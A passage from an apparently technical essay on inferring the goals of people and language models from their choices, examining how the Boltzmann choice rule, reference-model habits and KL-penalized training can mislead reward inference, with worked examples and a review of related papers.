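| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | Pass |

Lowering the temperature makes each majority larger but keeps the rates in the same order, so the weak and strong conditions give the same result at every temperature above zero. Wasson and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and Chawla and colleagues used each model's default.

If a model writes nothing before its one-token answer, the frequencies of its answers over many samples at a temperature of 1 will approach the probabilities that can be read directly. The Llama models also answered this way, so reading probabilities instead of sampling can't explain why their results favoured mixtures.

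The possibility of a mixture matters more for models that reason first, because each run might raise different considerations and then follow them consistently. That would produce a mixture that first-token probabilities can't reveal. The component counts give this idea little support. The effective number of components, averaged over the four tasks, was 3.1 for Qwen 2.5, which answered without reasoning, and 2.5 for GPT-OSS, which reasoned first.

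Reasoning may also make choices more orderly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models that used extra reasoning tokens followed the axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, much more closely. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in all five of their models and left its effect on transitivity an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to run the same model on the same pairs with and without reasoning, keeping the wording and option order fixed within each test.

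## What a wrong error model does to an inferred goal

Suppose an observer thinks an agent has either goal A or goal B, with equal probability. Goal A makes option A better than option B by 1 unit of utility, and goal B makes option B better by the same amount. Under the Boltzmann choice rule with $b = 1$, the agent picks the option that suits its goal 73% of the time. Each choice of A is therefore 0.73/0.27, or $e \approx 2.7$, times as likely under goal A as under goal B. If the agent picks A five times and its errors are independent, the odds in favour of goal A are $e^5$, or 148 to 1.

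But if the agent draws one ranking at the start, with a 73% chance that it matches its goal, and uses it for all five choices, the odds stay at 2.7 to 1, for the same reason as in the café and library example. The observer should be 73% sure of goal A, but the Boltzmann rule gives 99.3%.

Even a small chance that the agent behaves this way matters a lot. If the observer allows a 10% chance of it, the odds fall from 148 to about 9:

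$$\frac{0.1\times 0.731 + 0.9\times 0.731^5}{0.1\times 0.269 + 0.9\times 0.269^5} \approx 9$$

If an agent with goal B picks A all five times, it most likely made one early mistake and repeated it four times, because five independent mistakes are very unlikely. With a language model, the observer can avoid this problem by using five separate runs instead of five answers from one run.

### People who keep making the same mistake

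Human errors also tend to repeat. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is better. An observer who knows this and applies the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, because the rule treats each day's choice as independent.

They propose that a person instead draws a whole policy, meaning a plan for what to do in every situation, and keeps to it. The probability of a policy $\pi$ is

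$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(b\,J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy earns on average. Better policies are more likely, as under the Boltzmann rule, but each choice is now evidence about the next one. After four days, this model predicts route A.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann rule predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. Their own model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other players, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each player.

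The researchers told the models what the players were trying to achieve, so this was a test of prediction. A rule that predicts behaviour poorly can still recover the goal, so the researchers go too far when they argue that the Boltzmann rule can't recover a goal from behaviour if it can't explain behaviour when the goal is known. For example, if someone picks their preferred option 60% of the time and the rule predicts 99%, an observer using the rule would still identify the preferred option. The walker is a harder case, because an observer who didn't already know that route B was better would conclude that route A was.

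In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested goal inference on simulated people with various kinds of irrationality. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule hurt inference much more than differences between the kinds of irrationality did when the observer modeled each kind correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they plan only a few steps ahead and overlook a larger, more distant one. A Boltzmann chooser would go there only if the nearby reward were almost as good, so an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule overestimates how much the person values it.

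An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan give the example of a shopper who can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case they found, the robot takes the choice as strong evidence for the opposite of the person's real goal.

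### The best argument for the rule

There is a mathematical reason to expect a trained language model to follow something like the Boltzmann rule. Developers often train models by scoring their answers with a reward model and making high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if average reward were all that mattered, the ideal model would give the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this stage of training. Training then tries to maximize

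$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - k\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer, and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

The best possible distribution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{k}\right)$$

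where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$k\ln Z - k\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is a penalty for departing from $p^*$, so the total is highest when $p = p^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's actions.

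If the reference model assigns every answer the same probability, $p^*$ is exactly the Boltzmann rule, with reward as utility and $b = 1/k$. The model's randomness would then have the form that goal inference assumes, because the training objective favors that form. No comparable argument exists for the randomness in human decisions.

The argument depends on how training goes in practice. The formula describes the end point, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a model only approaches that point as training converges. Explicit penalties also often make little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in real training, such as average reward rising with the square root of the divergence from the reference model.

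The reward in the formula is also only the reward model's score. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which people comparing texts agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, so the score is at best a compromise between different preferences.

### When the reference model outweighs the reward

Reference models don't consider all answers equally likely. Suppose one favours A over B by 4 to 1, perhaps because A is the more common word, and the reward for B is higher by exactly $k$. After ideal training, the odds of A over B are

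$$4\times e^{-1} \approx 1.47$$

so the model still chooses A 60% of the time. An observer using the Boltzmann rule infers that it prefers A, although training rewarded B. The table shows how large the reward for B must be before the observer gets the preference right.

| Reward advantage of B | Model chooses A | Preference the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | A by $1.39k$ |
| $k$ | 60% | A by $0.39k$ |
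| $1.39k$ | 50% | None |
| $2k$ | 35% | B by $0.61k$ |
| $3k$ | 17% | B by $1.61k$ |

More runs make the observer more confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the observer again compares a goal that favours A by 1 unit with one that favours B by 1, and sees 60 choices of A and 40 of B. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by $e$ and each B divides them by $e$, so the odds in favour of that goal, which is the wrong one, are $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million to 1.

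When the reference model favours A, lowering the sampling temperature and weakening the training penalty have opposite effects. If A and B are single tokens, halving the temperature raises the share of A from 60% to 68%, while halving the penalty weight $k$ in training lowers it from 60% to 35%. In the Boltzmann rule, both changes look like an increase in $b$.

A model that usually chooses A can reasonably be said to prefer A, whatever its training rewarded, and this correctly predicts what the model will do with the same prompt. But the inferred goal can mislead an observer who applies it elsewhere. If a new wording makes the reference model neutral between the options, the trained model's share of A falls to 27%.

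### One behaviour, many possible goals

The 60/40 split fits a mild preference for A with a neutral reference model just as well as it fits a stronger preference for B with a reference model that favours A. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this ambiguity is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour, and show that any reward can produce any behaviour given a suitable planner.

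For example, someone who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and choose what they like. Or they may like coffee and choose what they dislike, or care about neither and pick tea out of habit. Watching them for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the length of a description, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as one with the right goal. Describing a person as an agent that cares about nothing and just follows its habits is simpler than any realistic account of their goals and biases. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because simplicity depends on the programming language used for the description.

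They conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption. Few people would seriously think that a language model tries to get what it dislikes, so in practice the extreme cases matter less than confusing a preference with a habit from the reference model. Knowing how developers trained the model helps distinguish the two, because it gives information about the planner that the model's choices don't.

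Beliefs are another unknown, as they were for the gamblers who misjudged the odds. We can safely assume that a dog wants food, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

### Which errors an inference can survive

Goal inference in machine learning is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly when it gives the right result despite a wrong error model. With unlimited data, an observer using the Boltzmann rule correctly identifies the best course of action if the agent's most likely choice in every situation is the best one. This condition can hold even if the agent slips at a constant rate, as long as that rate is low enough, and even if its rationality constant changes from one question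 to the next. The example with the 4-to-1 reference model fails the condition because the most likely choice is the worse one.

Recovering the full order of preference, including preferences between gambles, is much harder, because the observer's error model must be correct except for the value of $b$, and $b$ must be the same in every situation. Suppose an agent values A at 6, B at 3 and C at 1, and chooses in proportion to these values, so it picks A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The agent should prefer a coin flip between A and C to B, because the coin flip is worth 3.5 on average. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with $b=1$ infers values of $\ln 6 = 1.79$ for A, $\ln 3 = 1.10$ for B and 0 for C, which make the coin flip worth 0.90. The observer gets the order of A, B and C right but wrongly infers that the agent prefers B to the coin flip.

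Two later analyses disagree about how serious such errors are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in the model of a person can in theory produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove a more hopeful result. If the choice probabilities meet a condition called strong log-concavity, then on average

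$$(\text{reward error})^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\times(\text{model error})$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on how strongly the condition holds, and the model error is the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

Their experiments fit this result. In a simple maze, simulated people chose between a nearby reward and a larger one that was harder to reach. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred location shrank as the observer's model came closer to the players' behaviour.

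Inferring the goal was fairly easy in these experiments because the observer had only one unknown number to find. With the real players, the researchers also improved the observer's model by mixing in a growing share of a program trained to imitate those players, so the model was bound to become accurate eventually.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticize how Hong and colleagues measure reward error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite order. If one reward makes A better by 0.01 and the other makes B better by 0.01, an assistant acting on the wrong one would always make the wrong choice. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best and never establish when log-concavity holds.

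Skalse and Abate prove that under any smooth error model, small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, as measured by how rewards rank courses of action. For example, an agent that picks option A over option B 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to one that does so 49.9% of the time, but the Boltzmann rule assigns them opposite preferences. In tasks with many steps, slightly misjudging how much the agent discounts the future can also, in the worst case, lead to an inferred reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one.

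Worst cases don't show how often inference fails, and the experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that ordinary human biases do less damage. But the inferred preference can be wrong even when the error is within their bound. The 4-to-1 reference model meets the log-concavity condition if the possible utility gaps lie within a limited range. The inferred gap is off by $1.39k$, which is within the bound but large enough to reverse a true gap of $k$.

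The Boltzmann rule identifies goals accurately when its assumptions hold. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), simulated agents took nearly the shortest path to their goals, as the rule assumes. Given a complete path, a method based on the rule identified the goal 93.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a neural network that had to learn how the agents moved.

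### Inferring the goals of language models

Most attempts to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour try to recover the reward that developers used in training. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) does this for models trained to be less toxic. The recovered rewards approximated the original ones, and training with them often reduced toxicity at least as much as training with the originals. But the results depended on model size, and more than one reward could explain the same behaviour. Lower toxicity is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward is the right one, since a different reward might have worked just as well on these texts.

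*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on failures instead of treating all pairs of preferred and rejected answers alike, and claims a provable improvement. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using psychological models of human thinking as another benchmark for learned rewards. Comparing error models this way would be a useful check, because an inferred goal that stays the same when the error model changes deserves more trust than one that appears only under the Boltzmann rule.

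Researchers can also ask a model what its goal is. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), language model agents managed investments in long simulations, some over 140,000 tokens, and faced competing goals such as reducing emissions and making a profit. The goals that agents stated at the end generally matched their behaviour. But the agents' instructions included their original goal, so the task was easier than stating a goal that came only from training.

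Even a correct inference may not predict what an agent does in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and derive limits on how precisely its past behaviour can predict its actions in new environments.

### Separating a preference from a habit

Researchers can run experiments on language models that would be impossible with people. They can start as many fresh runs as their budget allows, and 10,000 runs would be enough to estimate a 60% choice rate to within about one percentage point. They can also compare answers within and between runs to test whether a model draws one ranking at the start of a run and keeps to it.

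Repetition can't explain why the rate is 60%. To investigate the cause, the researcher can swap the order of the options or look at the reference model's probabilities. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model can both produce a text and calculate the probability of producing it. The table shows three explanations for the 60% rate and what each predicts.

| Explanation | A listed first | A listed second | Reference model, A first | Reference model, A second |
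|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favours A by $0.39k$, no habit | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Reward favours B by $k$, habit of choosing A | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Reward favours B by $k$, habit of choosing the first option | 60% | 8% | 80% | 20% |

Changing the order exposes the habit of choosing the first option. Averaging the two choice rates, 60% and 8%, gives 34%, which correctly indicates a preference for B but puts its strength at $0.66k$. Averaging the log odds instead gives exactly $k$, as long as the habit is equally strong in both orders. Changing the order cannot distinguish a habit of choosing A itself from a real preference for A.

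The reference model's probabilities do distinguish these two. Rearranging the formula for ideal training gives

$$r(A)-r(B) = k\left[\ln\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

With the habit of choosing A, this is $k(0.39-1.39) = -k$, the correct reward gap in favour of B. A researcher who doesn't know $k$ can still tell that B has the higher reward, but not by how much. Researchers can't do this with people, because they can't question a copy of a person from before that person acquired their preferences.

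This method requires access to both models, and training that came close to the ideal. It is also harder to interpret when a model reasons before giving its verdict, because the reward then applies to the whole text. For a verdict $v$, the formula gives

$$\frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)} = \frac{1}{Z}\times \text{average of } \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{k}\right)$$

where the average is over the reference model's texts that end in $v$. If the reward model likes clear writing, and the arguments for B happen to be clearer than those for A, training will make B more common even if the reward model is indifferent between the verdicts themselves. To separate the two effects, a researcher could have the reward model score texts that make the same argument equally clearly but end in different verdicts.
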